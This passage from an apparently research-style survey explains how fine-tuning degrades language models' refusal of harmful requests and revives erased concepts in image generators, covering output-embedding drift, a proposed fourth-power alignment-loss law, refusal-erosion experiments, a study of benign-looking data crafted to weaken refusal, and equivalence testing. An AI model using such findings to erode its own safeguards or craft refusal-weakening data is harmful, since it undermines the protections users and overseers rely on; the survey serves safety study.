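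*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) has since found intruders in other architectures and derived a rule for how strong an adapter must be before they appear. In Mamba-2.8b, a language model that doesn't use attention, 45% of the layers had intruders after training at rank 256. FLAN-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model, had them in only 1% to 4% of its matrices. Mamba's perplexity was 9.8 with the adapter at normal strength, 14.2 at double strength, and 2,478 at quadruple strength. Doubling the adapter's strength doubles the change in a single layer's output for a fixed input, but the effect on the whole model can grow much faster.

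### Words that the new data leave out

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) looked for the parameters responsible for forgetting by freezing one group at a time and repeating the training. In their main experiments, they continued training models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code. Much of the forgetting came from the output layer, which holds one row of weights, called an output embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. In five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned about Korean. Freezing weights with similarly small gradients in the input embeddings or the middle of the network made almost no difference.

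The affected rows belong to tokens that rarely or never occur in the new data. At each position in the training text, the loss falls when the model raises the correct token's probability and lowers all the others. A token that never occurs is never the correct one, so every position pushes its logit down. The push is tiny if the token's probability is already low, but it is always in the same direction, and Adam scales it up.

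If a weight's gradient is 0.000001 at every step, Adam divides it by its typical size, also 0.000001, plus a small constant ε that normally equals 0.00000001. The weight therefore moves by 99% of the learning rate, almost as far as a weight with a large and consistent gradient. Raising ε to 0.0001 cuts this to about 1%. Han and colleagues made only this change, and only for the output layer. It removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion parameters and, on average, did not significantly reduce learning.

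For LoRA, the result depends on whether the output layer stays frozen, as it does by default. With a rank-16 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the loss on old text rose by 0.121, which is a 13% increase in perplexity. When the team also trained the output layer, the loss rose by 2.820, which multiplied perplexity by 17. Both versions started with exactly the base model's function. This is a practical risk because teams that add vocabulary for a new language often train the output layer along with the adapter. Raising ε for that layer removed 91% of the forgetting. Part of the forgetting came from the learning rate, which was ten times higher than for full fine-tuning, as is usual with LoRA.

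Han and colleagues tried to repair the damage afterwards by subtracting the common direction in which the unused rows had moved, but this reversed at most 4.6% of the forgetting. Their tests suggest that the same rows also contain changes that compensate for the drift. Removing only the drift leaves those changes with nothing to offset, much as in the example where deleting a branch left 2.5x.

These findings apply best when the new data use a different vocabulary. For Pythia-410M, another of the models, 34% of the tokens to be predicted in the old text were rare in the new mathematics data, compared with 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting rose in the same order, from 0.043 for mathematics to 0.080 for code and 0.657 for Korean. When the team instead fine-tuned three models on Alpaca's English instructions, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting in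 two of them and 12% in the third, which uses the same weights for its input and output embeddings. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% to 45% but also reduced learning. Ordinary fine-tuning of an English chat model on English data is closer to the Alpaca case.

### The fourth-power law

Most of these measurements compare a model before and after training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose a law for how the damage grows in between, and apply it to safety. They define alignment loss as the average fall in the log-probability of the responses that a well-behaved model should give. If the base model already gives exactly those responses with the right probabilities, the loss near the start is approximately

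½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the parameters move in a given direction.

The law depends on three conditions. First, F is large in only a few directions, so safety is sensitive to those and hardly affected by the rest. Second, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss starts out almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, as one might expect if the task is unrelated to safety. Third, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions as training proceeds. Springer and colleagues call this curvature coupling and measure its strength by a number γ.

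In outline, the derivation treats training as a smooth path that always follows the gradient downhill. After a short time t, the parameters have moved by

Δθ = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³,

where g is now the initial gradient for all the parameters and H describes how the gradient changes from place to place. The first term hardly touches the sensitive directions, by the second condition. The second term does, by the third condition, and after weighting by F its size there is at least ½γt². Alignment loss is half the square of that distance, so it is at least about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling t multiplies this by 2⁴, or 16.

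A model with two parameters shows how fine-tuning can gradually affect safety. The parameter p controls task performance, s controls safety, and both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −p − 0.1ps, and the alignment loss is 4s². At the start, the gradient for s is −0.1p = 0, so training moves only p, at a rate of about 1. As p grows, s begins to move too, and reaches about 0.05t². The alignment loss is therefore 0.01 at t = 1, 0.16 at t = 2 and about 2.6 at t = 4. A developer who checked only at t = 1 might conclude that the training was harmless.

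If the gradient points partly along the sensitive directions from the beginning, the distance grows in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t². Doubling the training time then only quadruples the loss, but the loss starts sooner. This is expected when the fine-tuning data contain harmful answers. Even a slight initial overlap makes the t² term larger than the t⁴ term at first, so the loss can grow as t⁴ at most during a middle period, after the t⁴ term has overtaken the t² term and while the approximation is still accurate.

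There are other cases in which one should not expect a factor of 16. In the derivation, t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Most training schedules lower the learning rate, so doubling the steps less than doubles t. Adam does not follow the gradient as the derivation assumes. A model that has nearly finished learning its task barely moves. The law also concerns a change in log-probability, so it does not carry over to the harmfulness rate. A harmfulness rate of 10%, for example, cannot grow sixteenfold because it cannot exceed 100%.

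The proof also has a gap. It shows that the alignment loss is at least a multiple of t⁴ minus an error that could be as large as a multiple of t³. For small t, the error can exceed the t⁴ term. At t = 0.1, for example, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. The lower bound can then be negative, so it doesn't constrain the loss, which is never negative. The two-parameter model has no such error, and the law may well hold more widely, but proving that would require a tighter bound on the error.

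Springer and colleagues tested the ingredients of the law on two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Using 100 safe responses, they estimated F for each weight matrix and found that a few directions dominated, as the first condition requires. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and calculated how strongly each total update overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the datasets that made the models more harmful mostly had higher overlap scores. One exception was a selection of 100 Alpaca examples that did a lot of damage but scored about the same as harmless data. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship between the scores and harmfulness. The team suggests intruder dimensions may be the reason, because they change which directions are sensitive.

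*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) supports the first condition but complicates the rest. Its comparison of F shows sensitivity concentrated in fewer directions for safety prompts than for science questions. It also reports that benign fine-tuning made safety behaviour more sensitive to changes in the feed-forward parts of the late layers. The simplest form of the law treats F as fixed. Springer and colleagues extend it to an F that changes, but the fourth power then holds only if the curvature coupling outweighs the effect of that change.

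The criticism that projection methods protect a model only at the start of training is fair if a method checks the gradient's direction only once. A projector that acts on every update keeps the total movement along the protected directions at zero, however much the gradient turns. But it can't follow the sensitive directions if they change, as *When Safety Routing Breaks* suggests they might.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a different theory, in which earlier alignment leaves a trace that further training weakens but does not erase. It predicts that a model that has lost its safe behaviour will relearn it much faster than it first learned it. This is compatible with a fourth-power loss in the outputs, because a model's behaviour can change a lot without the model losing the underlying ability.

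Springer and colleagues did not measure alignment loss at several points in time in any of their tests, so the exponent is still a prediction. They also did not measure γ, which takes too much computation for models of this size. The exponent would be easier to check. A team could fine-tune a model at a constant learning rate, save it after 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps, and measure the alignment loss of each copy. Growth by a factor of about 16 each time the number of steps doubles would support the law, while a factor of about 4 would suggest that the task had overlapped with safety from the first step.

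## Does refusal of harmful requests survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning often weakens a language model's refusal of harmful requests, even when the training data contain nothing harmful and the modified model starts out identical to the base model. In some experiments, a model stops refusing most harmful requests after training on 100 ordinary examples, while in others it refuses as often as before, or more often.

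### Adapters with and without an identical start

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, compared several ways of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca. They removed 1,902 examples related to safety and trained for one pass over the remaining 50,000 or so. They tested the model with 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 0.3% (one reply of the 330).

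| Method | Identical start? | Learning rate | Batch size | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | 0.00002 | 128 | 16.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | 0.00002 | 16 | 23.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | 0.00005 | 16 | 46.4% |
| LoRA | Yes | 0.0001 | 16 | 25.2% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | Yes | 0.01 | 16 | 26.4% |
| Prefix tuning | No | 0.01 | 16 | 24.8% |

The results don't show that adapters are worse for safety than full fine-tuning. The three adapters seem to do more damage than full fine-tuning with its usual settings, which gave harmful replies 16.1% of the time, but they were trained with a batch size of 16 instead of 128. That means about 3,100 updates in one pass instead of about 390. With the smaller batches, full fine-tuning produced 78 harmful replies, five fewer than LoRA, and with a higher learning rate it did worse than any adapter. When the training data were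 harmful, LoRA's rate of harmful replies reached 80.6%.

Of these methods, only prefix tuning does not start out identical to the original model. Like LLaMA-Adapter, it puts trainable vectors in front of the text, but it has no gates to block their effect at the start. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a formula for prefix tuning in which a single softmax covers both the prefix and the words, so the prefix affects the output from the start.

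*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) compares the usual starting values for a prefix, which are random numbers, the output of a small network, or vectors taken from real tokens. None of them prevents the prefix from affecting the model's output. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) found that starting from real words worked best and says this fits with preserving the original model "as much as possible", which is weaker than preserving it exactly.

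LLaMA-Adapter starts out identical to the original model, while prefix tuning does not. Both used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes, so comparing them is a rough test of whether an identical start helps preserve safety. It made no visible difference, with 87 harmful replies for LLaMA-Adapter and 82 for prefix tuning. The gap of five could easily be chance, and the methods also differ in other ways, such as which layers they modify. A better test would also measure the harmfulness rate with an untrained prefix attached, to show how much damage the prefix does before any training.

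### Refusal overridden rather than erased

*When Safety Routing Breaks* describes similar experiments on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers also gave copies of each model extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned every version on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples for five passes, then tested it on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests from Qi and colleagues, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives harmfulness rates in per cent, averaged over two runs.

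| Model and extra safety training | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, about 10,000 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 examples | 0.0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
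| Qwen, about 10,000 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Within each row, every run started from the same function, yet the results differ by as much as 73 percentage points. LoRA protected refusal well at 100 examples, or only about 20 updates. At 5,000 examples the protection was weaker, especially for Llama. Extra safety training reduced the starting rate to zero but did not reliably make the models more robust.

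The full fine-tuning settings were harsh. The standard Llama model's MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 after 100 examples, and to 28.0 after 5,000, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* calls the damage to general ability mild, but these scores suggest that training disrupted much more than refusal. A lower learning rate might have preserved more of the model's general ability and its refusal behavior. LoRA's result at 5,000 examples is harder to attribute to general damage, because MMLU fell by only 3.3 points while the harmfulness rate rose from 6.2% to 44.8%.

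The team examined the Llama version with the most safety training before and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, to find out what had changed inside the model. At each layer, they converted the model's internal values into logits, as if that layer were the last. They compared the highest logit among typical first words of a refusal with the highest among typical first words of a compliant answer.

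Suppose a model refuses a request because its refusal logit is 9 and its compliance logit is 7. If fine-tuning raises the compliance logit to 11, the model complies even though the refusal logit is still 9. The team observed a similar pattern after fine-tuning, when the refusal logit still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rose earlier and ended higher.

They also copied internal values from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the start of the reply. Copying the final layer's values restored 96.9% of the original lead of refusal over compliance. This reveals little about where the damage lies, because the final layer's values almost completely determine the next word, so copying them should restore the original choice in any case. Copying values at earlier layers had less effect. That result is more informative, because if an early layer had stopped recognizing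 harmful requests, repairing its output should have brought back most of the refusals.

Refusal was also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the harmfulness rate down to 0%. After 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Without further training, starting each reply with "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful, so most of that knowledge probably survived the fine-tuning.

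However, a model that has learned to refuse everything would also have a rate of 0%. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give a single fixed refusal. The model then refused all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, but also all 200 ordinary instructions they tried. After the repairs in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, scores on general tests mostly held steady, but multiple-choice tests would not reveal whether a model refuses ordinary requests.

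### How the loss develops during training

Wang, Hu and colleagues mainly study how specially designed, harmless-looking data can weaken refusal, but they also trained on ordinary data as a control. They fine-tuned three chat models on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, using LoRA adapters whose B matrix started at zero. After 300 updates of four examples each, a judge model scored the models' replies to AdvBench from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 1.13, compared with 1.01 before training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 1.04 and 1.00 after training.

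Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also kept refusing over a longer run. After 1,000 updates, it still averaged 1.04, and only 4% of its replies lacked a refusal phrase. When the team trained it on 1,000 dialogue summaries or 1,000 mathematics problems instead, 2% and 3% of its replies lacked one. On two other sets of harmful requests, the three models averaged between 1.08 and 1.69 after 300 updates on Alpaca, which Wang, Hu and colleagues describe as close to their starting behaviour.

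These results do not necessarily conflict with the 44.8% that LoRA reached in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. There, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 25,000 examples, counting repeats, at a learning rate of 0.0002. In the 300-update control, the same model trained on 1,200 examples at half that rate. Refusal may survive light LoRA training but fail under heavier training.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the decline within single runs. They trained LoRA adapters for ten passes at a learning rate of 0.000005, first on Qwen3-8B with 5,000 examples from Dolly, a set of instructions and answers written by Databricks employees. To interpret how the weights moved, they trained reference copies of the model, some to be harmful and one to prefer safe answers. The difference between each copy's weights and the original's gave a direction towards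 either danger or safety.

During training on Dolly, the weights moved steadily in the dangerous directions and hardly at all in the safe one. Much of this movement happened early. Over the first 6 units or so, a safety score calculated by another model fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

The team found this slow decline followed by a collapse in most of the combinations of three models and two datasets that they tried, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined more evenly on Alpaca. Larger datasets also had a disproportionate effect. With 3,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen3-8B moved about 8 units towards danger and its safety score fell from about 5 to 3.8. With 50,000 examples, it moved about 12 units, 1.5 times as far, but its score fell to −0.3, a drop more than four times as large.

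The slow start and rapid decline broadly match the fourth-power law of Springer and colleagues, but they don't test its exponent, because the safety score is not the alignment loss used in that law. Some of the overlap with the dangerous directions may reflect the style of training, because the harmful copies learned by imitating given answers, as the model did on Dolly, while the safe copy learned from preferences between answers. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that moving the weights directly along the dangerous directions made the model less safe, so the overlap is probably not just an artefact.

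Longer fine-tuning does not always weaken refusal more. With full fine-tuning on Alpaca, Qi and colleagues measured harmfulness rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat of 16.1% after one pass, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, the rates were 31.8%, 27.3% and 23.0%. A developer who tests only the final model could therefore miss a less safe version from earlier in training.

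The choice of examples can matter more than their number. Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored ordinary training examples for risk and fine-tuned models on sets of 1,000 with different scores. For Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, the harmfulness rate ranged from 2.6% to 71.3% across the sets. But careful selection does not fully protect a model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested sets of 100 examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with safety. These did less damage than random sets in five of six comparisons, but the harmfulness rate still exceeded 52% every time.

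### When fine-tuning makes a model refuse more

Li, Liu and colleagues independently retested SaLoRA, the adapter with a fixed safety module, in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned two small chat models for one pass on 5,000 Alpaca examples, then repeated the test with harmful material making up 5% of the data. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot".

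| Model | Training data | Before | Plain LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Ordinary | 82 | 95 | 99 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Ordinary | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5% harmful | 82 | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 5% harmful | 100 | 6 | 12 |

Plain LoRA on ordinary data did not reduce refusal in either model and seems to have increased it in Llama. The rise from 82 to 95 is hard to explain by the choice of requests, but the four further refusals with SaLoRA could be chance. When 5% of the data were harmful, SaLoRA prevented little of the damage. The good results its designers reported therefore seem to hold for ordinary fine-tuning but not for training that directly rewards harmful answers. This agrees with the findings of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues.

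One likely reason for the rise is that Alpaca contains examples related to safety. Qi and colleagues removed 1,902 of these, which made up 3.7% of the full set. A random 5,000 examples from the unfiltered set would include about 180 of them, far more than the 10 to 50 safety examples that restored refusal in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Alternatively, Llama may have declined some requests in words not on the list of refusal phrases, and fine-tuning may have changed its wording rather than its decisions.

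Even if the rise in refusals is real, Llama's behavior was not preserved, because its response to at least 13 of the 100 requests changed. The developer of a public chatbot may welcome such a change, but a hospital that relies on a model to discuss drug overdoses with its staff might find the model less useful. A higher refusal rate on harmful requests could reflect better judgment or a general tendency to refuse, so a test also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

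### Prompts, judges and chance

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure refusal. In experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 82% of the harmful requests in one set, 74% in another, and at most 2% in a set of jailbreak prompts, all before any attack or fine-tuning. A study that used only the jailbreak prompts would have found almost no refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

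The choice of prompts also affected Qi and colleagues' results. Their fully fine-tuned Llama-2 model had a harmfulness rate of 16.1% on their own benchmark, where GPT-4 judged the replies, and 5.2% on AdvBench, where they searched the replies for refusal phrases. The phrase search counts every reply without a refusal as harmful, so it should give the higher rate on the same prompts. The lower figure therefore probably reflects prompts that were easier to refuse. Hsu and colleagues, who also searched for refusal phrases, reported a rate of 86.7% for the same base model after training on Alpaca.

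System prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, also add variation. Qi and colleagues used each training set's usual system prompt for both training and testing, and they attribute the differences in the models' scores before fine-tuning to these prompts.

Measured harmfulness also depends on the judge model's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a test in which one judge evaluated six models using 12 versions of its instructions. DeepSeek V3's harmfulness rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates averaged 13.4 percentage points, or 10.8 points among versions that differed only in phrasing. Both averages exceed the 9.1-point gap between LoRA and the usual full fine-tuning settings in Qi and colleagues' experiment. Keeping the judge and its instructions the same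 still allows a fair comparison within one study, unless fine-tuning changes the style of the replies in a way that affects the judge's errors.

A model can also refuse a harmful prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four chat models, running each prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got responses that varied between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. The overall refusal rate is steadier than any single answer, but a developer who tries each prompt only once before and once after fine-tuning cannot tell which changes the training caused.

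*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned with different random seeds differ in safety, and recommends several runs despite the cost. It also warns that if two datasets differ in size, training on each for the same number of passes results in different numbers of updates, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the datasets' content. Some replies to requests for hate speech went along with the request but contained no offensive language, so failing to refuse is not always harmful.

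### Erased concepts in image models

Developers of image generators often try to change a model's weights so that it no longer draws unwanted content, such as nudity or weapons. This is called concept erasure, and fine-tuning can undo it much as it can undo refusal.

*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) found that erased concepts could return after fine-tuning, even when the user asked for something else. In one example, a model asked for an airplane drew an automobile, which the researchers had erased. Four of seven erasure methods showed this fault in at least one test, and the other three seemed robust to it. With one widely used method, concepts came back more strongly when the researchers had erased more of them at once.

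*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) also reports that suppressed concepts can reappear after fine-tuning on benign images. Its remedy is to train a separate LoRA adapter for safety and merge it with the task adapter only when the model generates images. Training on the new task then cannot overwrite the safety adapter, although the task adapter could still counteract it once the two adapters are merged.

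LoRA fine-tuning can reverse an erasure even though it starts from the erased model's exact function. In one LoRA experiment in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), 12 of 43 images labelled safe before fine-tuning moved to other categories afterwards. The sample is small, but the pattern was similar for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer FLUX. Fine-tuning also made the safety filter more likely to miss images it should have blocked.

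*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures safety before and after fine-tuning on harmless images, along with image quality and how well the images match their prompts. For most of the more robust erasure methods, LoRA preserved safety better than full fine-tuning did. Methods that were already weak failed with both. LoRA had a similar advantage with small amounts of data in *When Safety Routing Breaks*.

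The automated judge in *SPQR* makes enough mistakes to skew the measured rates of unsafe images. When Alam and colleagues checked it against the majority vote of three people on 250 images, it wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe images and missed about 11% of the unsafe ones. At those error rates, a model that produced no unsafe images would still have a measured rate of about 10%. If 10% of its images became unsafe, the measured rate would rise only to about 18%.

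Removing unsafe images from the training data also only partly solves the problem. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets of different sizes and with different shares of unsafe images. Even after they removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the images the model generated were unsafe. Filtering still helped, but later fine-tuning on entirely safe data raised the unsafe rate by 8.7 percentage points.

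Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation for why erased concepts return in *Erased but Recoverable*. When they fine-tuned an ordinary image generator, some attention heads (the separate attention computations that run in parallel within a layer) hardly changed. When they fine-tuned a model after concept erasure, the outputs of those heads ended up closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs did. An erasure that depends on changing these heads may therefore be easy to reverse. Their method leaves the stable heads alone and makes the erasure elsewhere. They report that it resists the return of concepts better after LoRA and two other kinds of fine-tuning.

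ControlNet's effect on safety appears to be untested. Its frozen weights would keep an erasure in place, but a trained branch changes what the decoder receives. Many erasure methods change how the model responds to text, but ControlNet also takes a guide image, so a sketch or body pose might bring back content that words alone no longer produce. A team could test this by comparing the rate of unsafe images with and without a trained branch, using the same prompts and random noise.

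## How can equivalence to the original model be tested?

Equivalence usually needs different tests before and after training. Before training, the modified model should compute the same function as the base model, so any difference beyond rounding error is a mistake. After training, the two models do differ, and the task is to show that the difference stays below a stated limit.

### Confirming identity before training

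A careful identity check takes six steps:

1. Before changing anything, run the base model on a fixed set of inputs and save all its logits to disk. Many libraries modify a model in place, so a "base model" still in memory may already contain the changes.
2. Switch both models to evaluation mode, and use the same machine, batches, numerical precision and GPU routines for both.
3. Compare every logit at every position and record the largest difference. If the vocabulary has grown, compare the probabilities too, because new tokens take probability from old ones without changing the old logits.
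4. Remove the branch and compare the logits with the saved ones again.
5. Put the branch back, set the weights that silence it to small non-zero values, and confirm that the logits change.
6. Restore the zeros, train a scratch copy for a few steps, and confirm that the branch's parameters move.

Comparing the modified model's logits with the original's can reveal a gate that starts at 1, a randomly initialized bias, duplicated units whose outgoing weights do not add up to the original, or dropout left on. Repeating the comparison with the added branch removed helps to locate the fault. If the difference disappears, the branch caused it. If it remains, something else changed, perhaps because the base model was loaded in a quantized format. If the models match only with the branch in place, the base weights have been altered and the branch offsets the change, as some LoRA variants do by design.

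The deliberate non-zero setting guards against a comparison that cannot fail, such as one that accidentally compares a model with itself. The short training run catches a branch that can never learn because both its gate and its output weights are zero. Evaluation mode can hide one kind of change, the effect of an inserted batch normalization layer, so models with such layers also need a comparison in training mode with dropout off.

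An unmodified model can fail an equivalence test against itself if the two runs are not made under matched conditions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice with the same command on 25,282 benchmark questions. Between the two runs, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Using a different type of GPU, a different number of GPUs or another serving program raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Where engineers cannot match the conditions, they can compare the base model with itself and treat the result as a noise floor. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) does this for a compressed model by varying the batch size and the order of the inputs.

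Matching outputs on a batch of inputs cannot by themselves prove that two models compute the same function. The functions 3x and 3x + 0.001(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) agree at 1, 2 and 3, but at 10 they give 30 and 30.504. Ruling out such cases requires a proof based on the architecture. Khemais gives one for blocks like those that *LLaMA Pro* adds. The proof requires zero output matrices and no biases, which an engineer can check by reading the stored parameters.

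However, the proof describes a network on paper, and the program may connect the block somewhere else. Comparing logits tests the program itself, but without the proof, Khemais's 1,600 matching logits would be weak evidence that the outputs match on all inputs. Since a program may switch to a different routine for long texts or large batches, the test inputs should include both.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

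Once training has begun, researchers often compare models with a significance test, which measures how surprising the results would be if the models were equally good. Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which ignores questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each remaining question is as likely to be a gain (only the modified model is right) as a loss (only the original is right). With 10 losses and 2 gains, the decline is significant at the usual 5% level, because equally accurate models would produce at least 10 losses in 12 such questions only about 1.9% of the time.

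The test is good at detecting changes. It flagged a drop of 0.3 percentage points in a 70-billion-parameter model, and a drop from 57.2% to 17.7% in another version revealed what was probably a bug in vLLM. But the test can miss a serious change when the sample is small. Suppose a base model refuses all of 50 harmful requests and the modified model answers 4 of them. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of four losses and no gains would be 1 in 16, or 6.25%, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level, even though the harmfulness rate has risen from 0% to 8%.

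To show equivalence, the tester must instead start by assuming that the models differ by at least some margin m, then use the data to reject that assumption. The standard method uses two one-sided tests. One must reject the hypothesis that the rate fell by m or more, and the other must reject the hypothesis that it rose by m or more. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −m and m.

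Suppose a team chooses a margin of 2 percentage points and sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to both models. The base model refuses 950 and the modified model refuses 945. The modified model answers 20 requests that the base model refused, and refuses 15 that the base model answered. The standard error of the difference is

√((p_d − δ²)/n),

where p_d is the share of requests whose outcome changed (0.035), δ is the difference in refusal rates (−0.005) and n is 1,000. This gives 0.0059, or 0.59 points. The observed difference lies 1.5 points above the lower margin and 2.5 points below the upper one. Dividing by 0.59 gives about 2.5 and 4.2. Both exceed 1.645, the threshold for the 5% level, so the refusal rates are equivalent within 2 points.

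The 90% confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to +0.5 points, so the same data would not support equivalence within 1 point. With 200 requests and the same proportions, there would be four changes one way and three the other, and the interval would run from −2.7 to +1.7. The team could then show neither a difference between the models nor equivalence within 2 points.

The team has to choose the margin in advance, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin just wide enough to contain it. The margin should also depend on the behaviour being tested. A margin of two percentage points may be trivial on a mathematics test, but if the original model answers 0.3% of harmful requests, the same margin would allow that rate to rise to 2.3%, more than seven times the original.

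Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of test items, assuming that the models' true rates are equal:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p_d / m².

For the refusal example, the formula gives 541 requests, and halving the margin quadruples that number. Singh intends the formula to give equal models an 80% chance of passing, but it gives them only about 60%, because a sample can fail by showing too large a difference in either direction. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises the requirement by 39%, to 750 requests. If the true rates differ slightly, the team needs still more.

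Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims from papers, model cards and software vendors that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had a numerical margin set in advance, and none came with question-by-question results for the relevant tasks. Of the 11 claims Singh could assess, ten used enough test items for a 2-point margin by the unadjusted formula, so sample size was seldom the main problem.

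A simpler calculation applies when the modified model never fails during the test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent prompts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is 4.9%, so zero failures in 300 prompts puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For n prompts with no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

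This bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample. Finding no failures in 300 direct English requests gives no bound for jailbreak prompts or requests in Korean. In the worst case, ten rewordings of each of 30 requests carry only as much information as 30 independent prompts, and the bound is 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognizes every failure.

### Equal scores, different answers

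A change in average accuracy shows only the net effect of answers gained and lost. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) proposed also reporting "flips", the share of answers that change between right and wrong. Singh has since measured flips in 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of flips was 12%. In 145 comparisons the two models had equal accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others on a set of 198 questions.

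Repeated runs by Kübler and colleagues show that some flips are only noise. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show that the number of flips is a poor guide to whether a model got worse. The last column gives the probability of losses at least this lopsided if the two versions were equally accurate.

| Version | Accuracy | Flips | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.43% | – | – |
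| Original, run again | 42.45% | 1.31% | 0.63 |
| Original, different GPU type | 42.58% | 2.73% | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 42.48% | 8.71% | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache and attention | 41.65% | 9.03% | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 40.70% | 12.63% | Below 0.00000000000001 |

The two 8-bit versions have almost the same share of flips, but only one lost accuracy. The other is fine for a team that wants the best answers, but neither suits a team that needs the original's answers, because both changed far more answers than rerunning the original would.

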